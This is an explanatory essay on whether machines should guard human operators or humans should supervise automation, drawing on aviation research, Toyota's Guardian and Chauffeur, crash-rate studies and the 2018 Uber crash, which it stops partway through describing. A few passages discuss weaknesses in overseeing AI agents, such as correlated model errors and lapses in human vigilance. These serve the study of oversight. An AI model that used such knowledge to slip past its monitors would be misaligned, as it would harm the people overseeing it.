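# Should AI Monitor Humans, or Should Humans Monitor AI?

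## The two arrangements and how to compare them

A person and a machine can divide a task in two ways. The person can act while the machine watches, as when a driver steers and the car brakes by itself just before a collision. Or the machine can act while the person watches, as when a car steers itself along a motorway and the driver is ready to take over. The choice comes up wherever a machine can do part of a skilled job but cannot safely do all of it, as in aircraft, hospitals and, more recently, offices where AI systems write software. Laws and company policies on AI usually call for "human oversight", which makes the person the watcher. The opposite arrangement is already in everyday use, for example in word processors that underline misspellings.

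### Wiener and Curry's two axes

Aviation faced this choice by the end of the 1970s, when cheap microprocessors had made it possible to automate much of what airline pilots did by hand. In *Flight-Deck Automation*, Wiener and Curry (1980) argued that the question was no longer whether the industry could automate a function but whether it should. They also distinguished automating control from automating monitoring. An autopilot automates control by moving the aircraft, while a warning system automates monitoring by checking how the flight is going while someone else flies. A cockpit can have a lot of one and very little of the other, so they drew the two as separate axes of one figure, each running from manual to automatic.

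| | The pilot controls | The computer controls |
|---|---|---|
| **The computer monitors** | The pilot flies by hand; automatic warnings check the flight | The autopilot flies; automatic alarms check the autopilot |
| **The pilot monitors** | The pilot flies by hand and keeps watch alone | The autopilot flies; the pilot watches it |

The upper left is a *guardian arrangement*, in which a person does the task while a machine watches and warns, corrects or takes over when it detects danger or error. Toyota calls a system of this kind Guardian and one that does the driving itself Chauffeur. The lower right is *supervised automation*, in which a machine does the task while a person watches and is expected to correct it or take over. Wiener and Curry's example was the automatic landing, where the autopilot flies all the way to the runway and the pilots keep their hands off the controls.

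They labelled the manual end of the figure "high workload" and "fatigue", and the automatic end "boredom", "complacency" and "erosion of competence". They had examples of the problems at the automatic end. In December 1972 an Eastern Airlines jet was approaching Miami on a clear night when a landing-gear light failed to come on. The crew had the autopilot hold 2,000 feet while they struggled with the bulb. The autopilot disengaged, and the aircraft sank in a slow spiral and hit the ground before any of them noticed. For erosion of competence, they had a letter from an airline's training manager about good first officers who had grown so passive after eight or nine months on a highly automated jet that the airline doubled their en-route training time when they moved back to an older type.

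By then, automatic monitoring had a mostly good record of its own. After the US Congress in 1974 required airliners to carry a ground proximity warning system, accidents in which aircraft flew into terrain fell dramatically. Wiener and Curry credited the device with much of the drop, but noted that pilots complained about its frequent false alarms. The number of warnings and caution alerts had also grown, by their count, from 188 on the Boeing 707 to 455 on the 747.

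### Does a person notice more as a monitor or as a controller?

Wiener and Curry left open when a person detects failures better by watching and when by actively controlling, a question that bears directly on the choice between the two arrangements. There are arguments for both. Someone at the controls feels the aircraft respond and may sense a fault through their hands, while someone who only watches has attention to spare.

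Experiments have supported both answers. In *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, Kessel and Wickens (1982) had eighteen people either control or watch a moving target on a display. The target's behaviour sometimes changed, and the controllers noticed the changes faster and more accurately. Practising control also made people better at monitoring, but practising monitoring did not improve their control. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of this research, describes a study with the opposite result, in which fifteen professional pilots landed a simulator in zero visibility. They missed failures only on the axis they were flying by hand, and never on the one the autopilot was flying.

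In 1981 the engineer William Rouse suggested that controlling helps when it gives the person direct cues to the failure and leaves them enough attention to use those cues, and that otherwise it only adds work. Gawron finds this explanation plausible, and the most recent test fits it fairly well. In *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*, Van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues (2025) put twenty pilots in a moving simulator, where each faced a slow engine failure and a slow build-up of ice, once while flying by hand and once on autopilot. The pilots took about 20 seconds to spot the engine failure in both conditions, since it showed on an instrument. No instrument showed the ice, and pilots noticed it after an average of 70 seconds when flying by hand and 78 on autopilot, a difference just short of statistical significance. On autopilot, eight of the twenty noticed the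 ice only when the aircraft began to stall. Two pilots flying by hand were just as late, apparently because they had been correcting for the ice without realising it.

The experiments undercut the assumption that a person becomes a better check on a machine simply by no longer operating it, but nobody can say that operating a machine is better than watching it in general.

### Bainbridge's ironies and the case for reversing roles

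The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that the problem goes deeper than attention. She defined an irony as a combination of circumstances that produces the opposite of what one would expect. Designers automate an industrial plant because they consider its operators unreliable. They then leave the operators to do whatever the designers could not work out how to automate, and to monitor the rest. People do this work badly, for reasons that have little to do with carelessness.

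One reason is the *vigilance decrement*, the tendency to miss more rare events the longer one watches for them. Bainbridge cited wartime-era research for the claim that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. She observed that making operators keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Another reason is *deskilling*, the loss of a person's ability to do a task unaided after relying on a machine. An operator who has watched for months has lost the fine timing that control needs, and takes over when something is already wrong and the task is harder than usual. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

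Bainbridge's sharpest point is that a company installs an automatic controller because it decides better or faster than a person, then asks a person to judge whether its decisions are right. If the two disagree, it is unclear whose answer should count. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," she wrote. She concluded that automatic alarms must watch for unlikely abnormalities, but then asked who would notice when the alarms fail. Better automation doesn't let a company save on training either, because an operator who hardly ever has to step in gets no practice in ordinary work and may need to be the best trained.

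By 1985 Wiener thought that the standard advice to have humans monitor automatic devices needed rethinking, and that designers should return the pilot to a more active role, with computers in support. The same idea reappeared when chatbots and "co-pilots" spread through office work. In *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, Sellen and Horvitz (2023) drew lessons from Bainbridge and from Wiener and Curry. They advised designers to consider carefully when AI should monitor people rather than the reverse, but gave no rule for deciding. Their example of AI monitoring people was the spelling and grammar checker, which lets the writer write and flags only mistakes.

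Sellen and Horvitz did describe a hazard that affects both arrangements: *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its silence, without enough checking. In the accidents they had in mind, some pilots followed the autopilot blindly, while others failed to act because no alert had told them to. Blindly following the machine is mainly a problem in supervised automation, but failing to act without an alert can happen just as easily under a guardian, if a driver comes to treat the absence of a warning as proof that the road is clear.

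Current writing on AI has its own names for the two arrangements. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) reserves "human-in-the-loop" for systems in which the AI decides and people correct it. It proposes "AI-in-the-loop" for systems in which a person decides with an AI's support, and argues that many systems described as human-in-the-loop are really AI-in-the-loop. Suppose a physician prescribes oral steroids for a diabetic patient's injured knee. The software acts as a guardian when it objects because of the diabetes, and the physician either explains that the pain is acute or changes the prescription. "AI-in-the-loop" is broader than "guardian" because it also covers software that proposes a list of treatments before the doctor has decided anything.

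Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that Bainbridge's irony applies fully to people who supervise AI agents (programs that carry out many steps on their own). Users approve one request after another until they stop reading them, and long use weakens the judgement that approval requires. They propose redesigning supervision to include deliberate points of friction, staff rotation and practice that maintains skills. They do not propose having AI monitor the humans instead.

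### Sharing control and trading control

Who monitors whom is separate from how the person and the machine divide control. Under *traded control*, they take turns controlling the same task. Under *shared control*, they act on it at the same time, and both inputs affect the result. The most common form in driving research is *haptic shared control*, in which both apply force to the same device, such as a steering wheel, and each can sense the other's force.

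Whether a machine is a guardian or is supervised does not determine whether it shares control with the person or trades it. *Automatic emergency braking*, a car system that brakes by itself only when a collision is imminent, is a guardian because it monitors while the driver drives. When it acts, it trades control by taking over the brakes completely for a moment and then giving them back. A system that nudges the steering wheel as the car drifts out of its lane is also a guardian, but it shares control. A warning alone does neither, because the person keeps all of the control and may ignore the warning.

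*Partial automation*, by contrast, is supervised automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed continuously while the driver must keep watching the road. Most versions trade control, since the driver takes over by switching the system off or overriding it, but an engineer could build one in which driver and machine steer together all the time. The line between guardian and supervised machine would then blur, because each party would be both acting and correcting the other. Engineers still disagree about whether cars should share control or trade it, and resolving that would not settle who should be watching.

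### The comparison formula

Both arrangements let some errors through, so we can compare them by which lets through fewer. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, gave a simple criterion for choosing between a person and a machine to detect failures. It uses the probabilities that each will miss a failure or raise a false alarm, the harm from wrong decisions and the benefit from right ones, and how often failures occur. Comparing a guardian with supervised automation also requires the error rates of the party that acts, because that party changes along with the one that watches, and people and machines make errors at different rates.

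Two quantities describe the watcher. The *catch rate* is the share of the acting party's errors that the watcher detects and corrects in time. A *false intervention* is a correction or takeover made when the acting party was right. This is the vocabulary of signal detection, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring in the same way. In that framework, the watcher searches for cues that something is wrong, and can succeed only if those cues are accessible, arrive in time and stand out.

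Let *h* be the person's error rate, *c_M* the machine's catch rate, *f_M* its false intervention rate (how often it steps in when the person was right) and *g* the chance that a false intervention does harm. Then, per task:

Errors left under a guardian = *h*(1 − *c_M*) + (1 − *h*) × *f_M* × *g*

The first term counts the person's errors that slip past the machine. The second counts new errors that the machine causes by interrupting someone who was doing fine. For supervised automation the roles swap. With *m* as the machine's error rate, *c_H* as the person's catch rate and *f_H* as the rate at which people override a machine that was right:

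Errors left under supervised automation = *m*(1 − *c_H*) + (1 − *m*) × *f_H* × *g*

(The value of *g* need not be the same in both, since a person's mistaken override and a machine's may do different damage.)

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a person does 10,000 tasks and gets 2% of them wrong. A guardian catches 80% of those errors. It also wrongly intervenes in 0.1% of the tasks the person got right, and does harm in half of those cases. In the automated alternative, a supervisor catches 40% of the machine's errors and, for simplicity, never overrides it wrongly.

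| Arrangement | Errors made | Errors caught | Harm from false interventions | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone, *h* = 2% | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Guardian, *h* = 2%, *c_M* = 80% | 200 | 160 | about 5 | about 45 |
| Supervised automation, *m* = 1%, *c_H* = 40% | 100 | 40 | ignored | 60 |
| Supervised automation, *m* = 0.5%, *c_H* = 40% | 50 | 20 | ignored | 30 |

Supervised automation therefore does worse than the guardian arrangement if the machine errs half as often as the person, but better if it errs a quarter as often. The two arrangements break even when *m* is near 0.75%. Leaving out false overrides makes supervised automation look slightly better than it is. If supervisors made them at the guardian's rate and with the same chance of harm, the break-even point would drop to about 0.67%.

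False interventions look negligible in the table only because their rate is 0.1%. That rate applies to the 9,800 tasks that were going well, so at 1% the guardian would do harm 49 times and leave about 89 errors, more than either version of supervised automation. A minor fault can also trigger a false intervention that does serious harm. Wiener and Curry describe a small airliner whose right engine had a device that turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind when the engine loses power, so that a hurried crew will not shut down the wrong engine. Just after take-off from Los Angeles, a broken hose triggered the device on a healthy engine. The crew then shut down the other engine, the aircraft came down in the Pacific, and people died.

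The formula counts all errors equally, though they are seldom equally serious. It also treats *h* as fixed, although a person who relies on the guardian may become less careful. If that raised *h* from 2% to 3% in the invented example, the guardian would leave about 65 errors and do worse than the machine with *m* = 1%.

### Where the catch rates come from

An error is caught only if the watcher detects it and someone then corrects it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of AI checks on payments in the US food-assistance programme, models these steps separately. The AI flags 80% of the errors it could in principle detect, and a human reviewer corrects 80% of the real errors flagged, so 64% of detectable errors are caught. The rate for all errors is lower, because the AI cannot detect some types however well it performs. The second step can also fail completely.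 Wiener and Curry report an approach in which the ground proximity warning went off three times, but the captain carried on, crossed the runway threshold 61 knots too fast and ran off the far end.

The watcher's general accuracy is also a poor guide to its catch rate. The catch rate depends only on the cases the acting party gets wrong, and these are often hard for everyone. Fog that hides a cyclist from the driver may hide the cyclist from the camera too. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) shows how large this effect can be with two AI agents that judged the same 82,332 cases. Each was wrong about 19 to 20% of the time. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong in 3.8% of cases, but the actual figure was 13.4%. So when the first agent was wrong, the second was right only about 31% of the time, far below the roughly 80% that its overall accuracy would suggest.

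*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable language models make more similar mistakes. A person and a machine probably have less in common than two language models do, which would favour pairing them. But that is a guess until someone measures it on real errors, and a weaker guess when the person drafted the work with help from a similar model. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) likewise concludes that overseers pairing two models should measure shared error directly, and not infer independence from the models' accuracy or different origins. Overseers' own impressions can't replace this measurement either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing AI agents felt about equally confident on every task, while their detection of defects varied substantially.

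The human catch rate may fall as the machine improves. Gawron's review includes a study in which people who ran a simulated engine task by hand detected 70% of malfunctions, while people who watched an automated version detected fewer than 40%. In a companion experiment, people detected a smaller share of the automation's failures the more reliable it was. Wiener and Curry had guessed that operators of very unreliable equipment expect trouble and get good at handling it, whereas equipment of middling reliability is "insidious" because operators trust it more than they should. Wiener's *Cockpit Automation* (1985) suggested directly that reliability might be part of the problem. Engineers also tend to fix the obvious faults first, so the remaining errors may be the hardest for a person to see.

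Suppose engineers cut the invented machine's error rate from 1% to 0.7%, and the supervisor's catch rate drops from 40% to 10% as a result. The pair now leaves 63 errors instead of 60, so the better machine has made the system slightly worse. At *m* = 0.5% and the same 10% catch rate, the pair leaves 45 errors, which ties with the guardian, although the table showed the pair clearly ahead. Because the catch rate cannot fall below zero, a machine with an error rate under about 0.45% beats this guardian even if the supervisor catches nothing.

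## Toyota's Guardian and Chauffeur, and what crash records show

Cars are useful for comparing the two arrangements because many models sold since the mid-2010s have both emergency braking that guards the driver and partial automation that the driver must watch. Toyota planned to go further and build a guardian and a self-driving system from the same software. Its reasoning explains why an engineer might prefer a guardian. The evidence on whether guardians prevent crashes comes from police reports and insurance claims involving ordinary cars.

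### Two uses for the same software

The Toyota Research Institute, which opened in 2016, developed Guardian and Chauffeur in parallel. In a speech transcribed in the institute's *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2017 CES*, Pratt, who ran the institute, called the two systems' perception and planning software "basically the same". Both systems have to recognise what is on the road, predict how it will move and work out a safe path. Chauffeur follows that path for the whole trip, while Guardian needs it only when the driver is heading for trouble. Pratt described anti-lock brakes, stability control and automatic emergency braking as early forms of Guardian.

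Pratt wanted a guardian because he thought full automation was many years away. About 35,000 people had died on US roads the year before, and he doubted that the public would accept machines that killed even half as many. He also distrusted partial automation. A car that lets its driver read or text, and gives 15 seconds' warning before handing back control, has to spot trouble about 1,500 feet ahead at 65 miles per hour. Pratt worried that drivers who had to supervise the car instead would over-trust it more as handovers became rarer, because their trust would build up over the many miles between handovers.

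In its summary of Pratt's 2017 speech and in later documents, the institute uses the name Chauffeur only for cars that drive themselves without a supervising driver. The name is easy to mistake for supervised automation, and in the speech itself Pratt applied it to a range of systems that included some a driver must watch. But in December 2019 he wrote for Toyota that the goal was a vehicle that drives "ultimately without human oversight or fallback responsibility". The choice between Guardian and Chauffeur is therefore about whether a person drives at all, not how well a person would monitor Chauffeur.

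Toyota Research Institute's *TRI Releases Video Showing First Demonstration of Guardian and Chauffeur* describes four scenarios that the institute showed in September 2017, two in each mode, using one test car on a closed course. In Chauffeur mode, the car changed lanes to avoid hay bales. When it came up behind a stalled vehicle with another car travelling alongside, it slowed to let that car pass and then went round the stalled vehicle. In Guardian mode, it steered through a bend when the driver's eyes closed and he or she failed to turn the wheel. When the vehicle in front swerved, revealing debris that the driver might not have seen, Guardian steered around the debris.

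The demonstrations showed that one set of sensors and software could do both jobs. A few staged manoeuvres can't establish how often the system would catch a driver's mistake, still less how often it would take control from a driver who was doing fine. The demonstrations also showed that a guardian system has its own handover problem. After Guardian has steered a sleeping driver round a bend, it must keep control until the driver is fit to take over, and the test car had an alert that prompted the driver to do so. MIT's *Driving a human-machine collaboration* reports a talk in which the MIT roboticist John Leonard likewise showed Guardian driving for an inattentive person and later offering to return control.

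### Envelope control, and a guardian for the machine

In the 2017 scenarios, Guardian took control from the driver and then handed it back. Toyota Research Institute's *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2019 CES* introduces a smoother approach, "blended envelope control", in which the driver and the system share control. The idea comes from modern fighter jets, where the pilot's stick doesn't move the control surfaces directly. A computer translates the pilot's intention into movements that keep the aircraft stable and within a set of safe limits, called the envelope. In Pratt's car, a driver well inside the envelope feels fully in control. Near the edge, the system begins to nudge the car back, and its influence grows gradually.

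Toyota acknowledged in its press release that this is much harder in a car than in a jet. A jet's limits come mostly from the physics of flight, while a car's also depend on everything around it and what each of those things will do next. If the software misjudges a cyclist's path, it puts the edge of the envelope in the wrong place, and the driver feels a push away from a safe line. Blending makes a false intervention gentler but also harder for the driver to notice.

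Pratt's main example was a real three-car crash on a Californian motorway, which one of the institute's test cars recorded while a person was driving it. Engineers rebuilt the crash in simulation and then on a test track with a soft dummy vehicle, and concluded that the best response for Guardian was to accelerate out of the way. The exercise was useful engineering, but it doesn't show what Guardian would have done that day, because the engineers had studied the crash at length before the system faced it.

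Pratt also proposed using Guardian to monitor self-driving systems. Toyota planned to make it standard on the e-Palette, an electric shuttle for transport companies, which could then install any firm's self-driving system with Guardian as a "redundant check". This arrangement fits the cell of Wiener and Curry's table where computers do both the monitoring and the controlling. Shared errors are also a problem here. If Guardian and Toyota's own Chauffeur use basically the same software to detect what is on the road, Guardian will probably miss much of what Chauffeur misses. Guardian would be a more independent check on another company's system, which the plan allowed.

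The industry's usual scale for automated driving has no obvious place for a guardian system. It runs from Level 0, where the person does everything, to Level 5, where the car can drive anywhere without help. Ryan Eustice, who led the institute's automated driving work, made this point at a conference covered in Mobility Engineering Technology's *As Early Autonomy Questions Roil the Industry, Toyota Hews to Driver-Enhancement Philosophy*. The scale ranks cars by how much of the driving they do, and a guardian may do almost none even though it is capable of much more.

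### Both tracks in 2026

In 2017 the Toyota Research Institute predicted that Guardian could probably be deployed sooner and more widely than Chauffeur. Simpler versions of Guardian are now common, but no car on sale appears to have the full system. The research continues. *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025), co-written by institute researchers, describes a way to teach advanced driving skills through haptic shared control. The institute also advertised a summer 2026 internship, *Human Interactive Driving Intern*, for a student to work on safety guarantees for shared control.

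The e-Palette has started out with a human supervising the automation, although Toyota had chosen the shuttle for the arrangement Pratt described, in which one machine guards another. The current version went on sale in Japan in September 2025. According to Toyota UK's *What is the Toyota e-Palette?*, it controls its own steering and speed while a human safety operator on board watches. Toyota aims to introduce a higher level of automation in 2027, with the vehicle monitoring the road itself.

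On 30 October 2026, Toyota (2026) announced that it would build driverless electric cars that use the driving system of Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. The two companies plan to begin testing a fleet in Japan in 2027 and are still exploring what to do for privately owned cars. Toyota mentioned neither Guardian nor Chauffeur in the announcement.

### How many crashes do guardians prevent?

Toyota has published no crash rates for Guardian, so the best available test is automatic emergency braking. The largest study of it is *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) by PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The non-profit MITRE carries out PARTS's analyses. The partners combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles from nine manufacturers with 21.2 million police-reported crashes in 16 states.

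To allow for how much each car was on the road, PARTS compared how often cars ran into the vehicle ahead with how often another vehicle ran into them from behind. Emergency braking should reduce the first kind of crash without much affecting the second. After adjusting for differences in cars, drivers and conditions, PARTS found that emergency braking cut front-to-rear crashes by 49% (95% confidence interval 48% to 50%). The reduction rose from 46% in the oldest models to 52% in the newest. PARTS's follow-up on injuries, *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), put the reduction at 55% for crashes with moderate or worse injuries.

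The 49% measures the reduction in crashes, not the share of errors that the system catches. This makes it more useful in one way, since it already includes any extra crashes by drivers who grew careless expecting the car to brake. For this type of crash, the guardian has not raised people's own error rate enough to cancel its benefit, which was the worry from the comparison formula.

Other guardian systems are much less effective at preventing crashes. Emergency braking for pedestrians and cyclists reduced the relevant crashes by 9%. Lane departure warnings alone had no statistically significant effect on crashes in which cars ran off the road, and warnings combined with lane keeping, which steers the car back, reduced those crashes by 5%. Toyota's Guardian scenarios involved steering round bends and obstacles, which is closer to lane keeping than to braking behind another car. The success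 of emergency braking behind other cars is therefore weak evidence that a more ambitious guardian would work equally well.

PARTS also looked at cars that combined lane keeping with lane centering, the continuous steering used in partial automation. These ran off the road 4% less often than cars with no lane system, about the same as the 5% for lane keeping without centering. In the raw counts, the ratio of run-off-road crashes to rear impacts from other vehicles was about 40% lower for cars with lane centering than for those with no lane system. Nearly all of that gap disappeared when PARTS adjusted for other differences, such as how new the cars were. Without such adjustments, comparing cars with and without a new feature can be badly misleading.

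### Adding partial automation to a guardian

The most direct comparison of the two arrangements on real roads comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers. In *Convenience or safety system?*, IIHS researcher Cicchino (2024) asked whether partial automation prevents crashes beyond those that emergency braking and lane departure prevention (another name for lane keeping) already prevent. She used police reports from 17 states to study Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMW and Mini cars from 2013 to 2017.

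She used vehicle identification numbers to identify each car's systems. She estimated mileage from odometer readings and adjusted for the driver's age and sex, the state and the model year. For rear-end crashes, she sorted the Rogues into four groups: those with no crash prevention system, those with emergency braking, those that also had adaptive cruise control (which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead), and those with both of these plus partial automation. For lane departures, she used three groups: no lane system, lane departure prevention, and lane departure prevention plus partial automation.

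She focused on motorways and similar limited-access roads, which the makers had designed the automation for. She then repeated the analysis on roads with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less, where drivers seldom use it. If partial automation were preventing crashes, it should show a clear benefit on the faster roads but little on the slower ones.

Rogues with emergency braking had 49% fewer rear-end crashes per mile on limited-access roads than Rogues with no such system. Those that also had partial automation had 62% fewer, but the results on slow roads make that additional gain less clear. The figures below are ratios of crash rates, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A ratio of 0.74 means 26% fewer crashes.

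| Partial automation plus crash prevention, compared with crash prevention alone | Limited-access roads | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan, rear-end crashes | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) | 0.57 (0.41–0.80) |
| Nissan, lane departures | 0.75 (0.56–1.00) | 0.69 (0.51–0.93) |
| BMW and Mini, lane departures | 0.89 (0.68–1.17) | No significant difference |

The Rogues with partial automation did at least as well on slow roads, where the system was probably off most of the time, so something else about these cars or their owners must explain much of the difference. One possible explanation is better headlights, which IIHS (2024) reports were more common on Rogues with partial automation. The lane departure gap was also largest in the dark. Owners who chose to pay for the optional system may also drive differently from those who didn't.

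Cicchino could not test rear-end crashes for the BMWs because the cars with adaptive cruise control or partial automation also had better emergency braking. She concluded that there was "no convincing evidence" that partial automation prevents crashes. IIHS president David Harkey went further and called it "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats".

Insurance claims show a similar pattern. The Highway Loss Data Institute, a sister organisation of IIHS, studied the same models in 2021 and found that claims for damage to other people's property were 8% lower for Rogues with emergency braking and 13% lower for BMWs with it. Partial automation brought no significant further reduction for either make. These percentages are much smaller than 49% because the claims cover every kind of crash, including scrapes in car parks that front emergency braking isn't designed to prevent.

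IIHS's most recent study, *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026), looks at what happens when cars have more guardian features. It covers six bundles of features on Mazdas from model years 2015 to 2023. Front emergency braking alone was associated with a 13% drop in property damage claims. The largest bundle, which added pedestrian detection, emergency braking in reverse, lane departure prevention and several other features, was associated with a 39% drop. Injury claims by other people fell by 9% with the smallest bundle and 21% with the largest, though the 21% drop was not statistically significant.

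Apart from adaptive cruise control and automatic high beams, almost everything in the largest Mazda bundle warns or intervenes while a person drives. The study therefore supports guardians as a group, but it can't show how much each one adds, because the larger bundles came on newer cars with improved versions of the older features. One addition, an alert for tired or distracted drivers, made no visible difference. It may have been active too rarely to affect claims, since it starts working only after about 20 minutes at between 41 and 86 miles per hour.

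### False braking and systems that drivers switch off

A guardian that brakes for no reason can cause the kind of crash it is meant to prevent, because the driver behind may not stop in time. In 2019 Mazda recalled about 35,000 Mazda3 cars in the United States because their emergency braking could engage with nothing in the way. NHTSA opened an investigation into Honda's Accord and CR-V in 2022 after drivers complained of similar braking, and in 2024 widened it to about three million vehicles.

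The crash studies are poorly designed to detect rear impacts caused by false braking. Cicchino counted a rear-end crash only when the study car hit the vehicle in front. The Mazda study's property damage claims covered damage caused by the Mazda's driver, but when a Mazda stops suddenly and is hit from behind, the claim usually falls on the other driver's insurance. The PARTS method could even make this harm look like a benefit. It measures how often cars hit the vehicle in front relative to how often they are hit from behind, so if false braking causes more impacts from behind, cars with emergency braking will seem to hit the vehicle in front less often.

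This bias is probably small. It could account for the whole 49% reduction only if false braking nearly doubled how often other vehicles hit these cars from behind. Cicchino avoided the problem by measuring exposure in miles, and her figure for the Rogue was also 49%. But a small bias in the estimate doesn't mean false braking does little damage. Of the errors in the comparison formula, these studies measure the ones the guardian misses much better than the new ones it creates.

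Drivers can also switch the guardian off. IIHS reports that most people leave crash avoidance features on all the time, but lane systems are an exception. Cicchino cites research showing that only about half of drivers keep lane departure prevention on, even in cars that remember the setting. The Rogues in her study didn't remember it, so drivers had to turn the system on for every trip. PARTS knew only which systems a car had when it left the factory. If half the drivers in its study had switched lane keeping off, and they were no more or less accident-prone than the rest, the 5% reduction would correspond to about 10% for those who left it on, still far below the reduction from emergency braking. Needless corrections therefore lower a system's catch rate, because some annoyed drivers switch it off.

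The features also have smaller drawbacks. In the Mazda study, most were associated with a higher average cost per claim, partly because crashes damage expensive sensors, although total losses from property damage claims still fell for nearly all of them. The technology may also fail more often in some conditions. In PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), cars with emergency braking made up a larger than usual share of those that ran into the vehicle ahead when the driver was older, the road was curved or the surface was wintry. PARTS treats these as places to look for weaknesses, since it didn't know whether the braking had been on and didn't directly test how well it worked.

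### What the crash studies leave open

Defenders of partial automation have several good replies to Cicchino's study. One is that the study found no added benefit from partial automation, but it didn't find harm. Every car with partial automation in the study also had a guardian, and these cars did no worse than cars with a guardian alone.

Her results are also compatible with large effects, because drivers choose when to switch the automation on. Cicchino cites data on Super Cruise, General Motors' partial automation system. Owners of 28% of equipped cars never used it, and the rest used it for an average of 40% of the miles where it was available. That works out at roughly 29% of the available miles across all equipped cars. If a system used that much halved the crash rate whenever it was on, equipped cars would have only about 14% fewer crashes overall. Her interval for the BMWs runs from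 32% fewer crashes to 17% more, so she could easily have missed either that benefit or the harm from a system that raised the crash rate by half whenever it was on.

The cars were also between five and eleven years old when IIHS published the results, and Cicchino notes that both makers have since replaced the systems. The PARTS data on lane centering include cars up to model year 2023 and show no clear improvement over time, but they cover only one component of partial automation and one type of crash. Cicchino summarises another study, of General Motors cars with Super Cruise, that also found no meaningful difference in crash risk. Nobody has yet run a comparison as careful as hers on the most capable systems of 2026.

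Without such a study, the most prominent figures come from Tesla. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system steers, brakes and accelerates on city streets and motorways, but the driver must keep watching. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, reports that Tesla promotes the system as having nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* (Carscoops, 2026) covers a similar claim and US senators' demand for evidence.

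Part of any such gap comes from where people use the system. According to figures Cicchino cites, interstates carried 26% of the miles driven in the United States in 2021 but had only 10% of the crashes. A system that had no effect on safety, but that people used only on interstates, would therefore appear to have 62% fewer crashes per mile than the national average. This explains less of Tesla's gap, because Motorhead reports that 42% of the miles in Tesla's October 2026 figures were away from highways. If Tesla's highway miles resemble interstates, a system with no effect on safety would look about 27% better than average with that mix, far short of a factor of nine.

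The rest of the gap could be a real benefit. It could also come from newer cars, emergency braking, drivers who take over when conditions get difficult, or differences in what counts as a collision. The right comparison would be with similar Teslas on similar roads, with emergency braking on and the automation off. Cicchino describes a partial attempt at this by Noah Goodall, who adjusted Tesla's earlier Autopilot figures for motorway driving. After the adjustment, the crash rates with and without Autopilot were closer than Tesla had reported.

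The figures from Tesla's critics also have problems. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counted 236 crashes in July 2026 that involved Tesla's driver assistance systems, four of them fatal. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, report further deaths and point out that the federal records are heavily redacted. Such counts can rise simply because people are using the system more. To address this, Motorhead compares crashes with miles and argues that crashes have grown faster. But city driving has also become a larger share of the total, so that trend alone can't show that the software has got worse on any given road.

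Even a fair crash rate for a supervised system would measure the driver and the machine together. Suppose one machine makes 100 dangerous errors in a million miles and drivers catch 99, while another makes two and drivers catch one. Both would have one crash on record, although the first relies far more on its drivers to prevent crashes. Readers could tell the two apart only if companies published how often drivers took over and how many of those takeovers prevented a crash.

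## The 2018 Uber test-car crash and human vigilance

On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road. Uber's equipment had recorded the road, the software's decisions and the face of the woman whose job was to supervise the car. Crash rates can't show how often a supervising driver corrects a self-driving car's mistakes or fails to, but these records were detailed enough to show one failure from start to finish. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents but does not assign legal blame, reconstructed the events in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

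### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own driving system. On routes Uber had mapped, the system did all the driving, including lane changes and stops at traffic lights. The operator in the driver's seat had to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, and take over in an emergency. The speed limit was 45 mph.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Uber's software | The operator |
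|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 44 mph | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Detects her by radar and labels her a vehicle, outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Labels her "other", stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "other", predicting that she will stay put or move along the next lane | Looking down |
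| 2.6 to 2.5 | 45 mph | Labels her a bicycle, first stationary, then moving along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Labels her "other", stationary and partly in the car's lane; plans to steer round her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Labels her a bicycle, fully in the car's path; holds off braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
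| 0.02 | 39 mph | Disengages when the operator steers | Turns the wheel |

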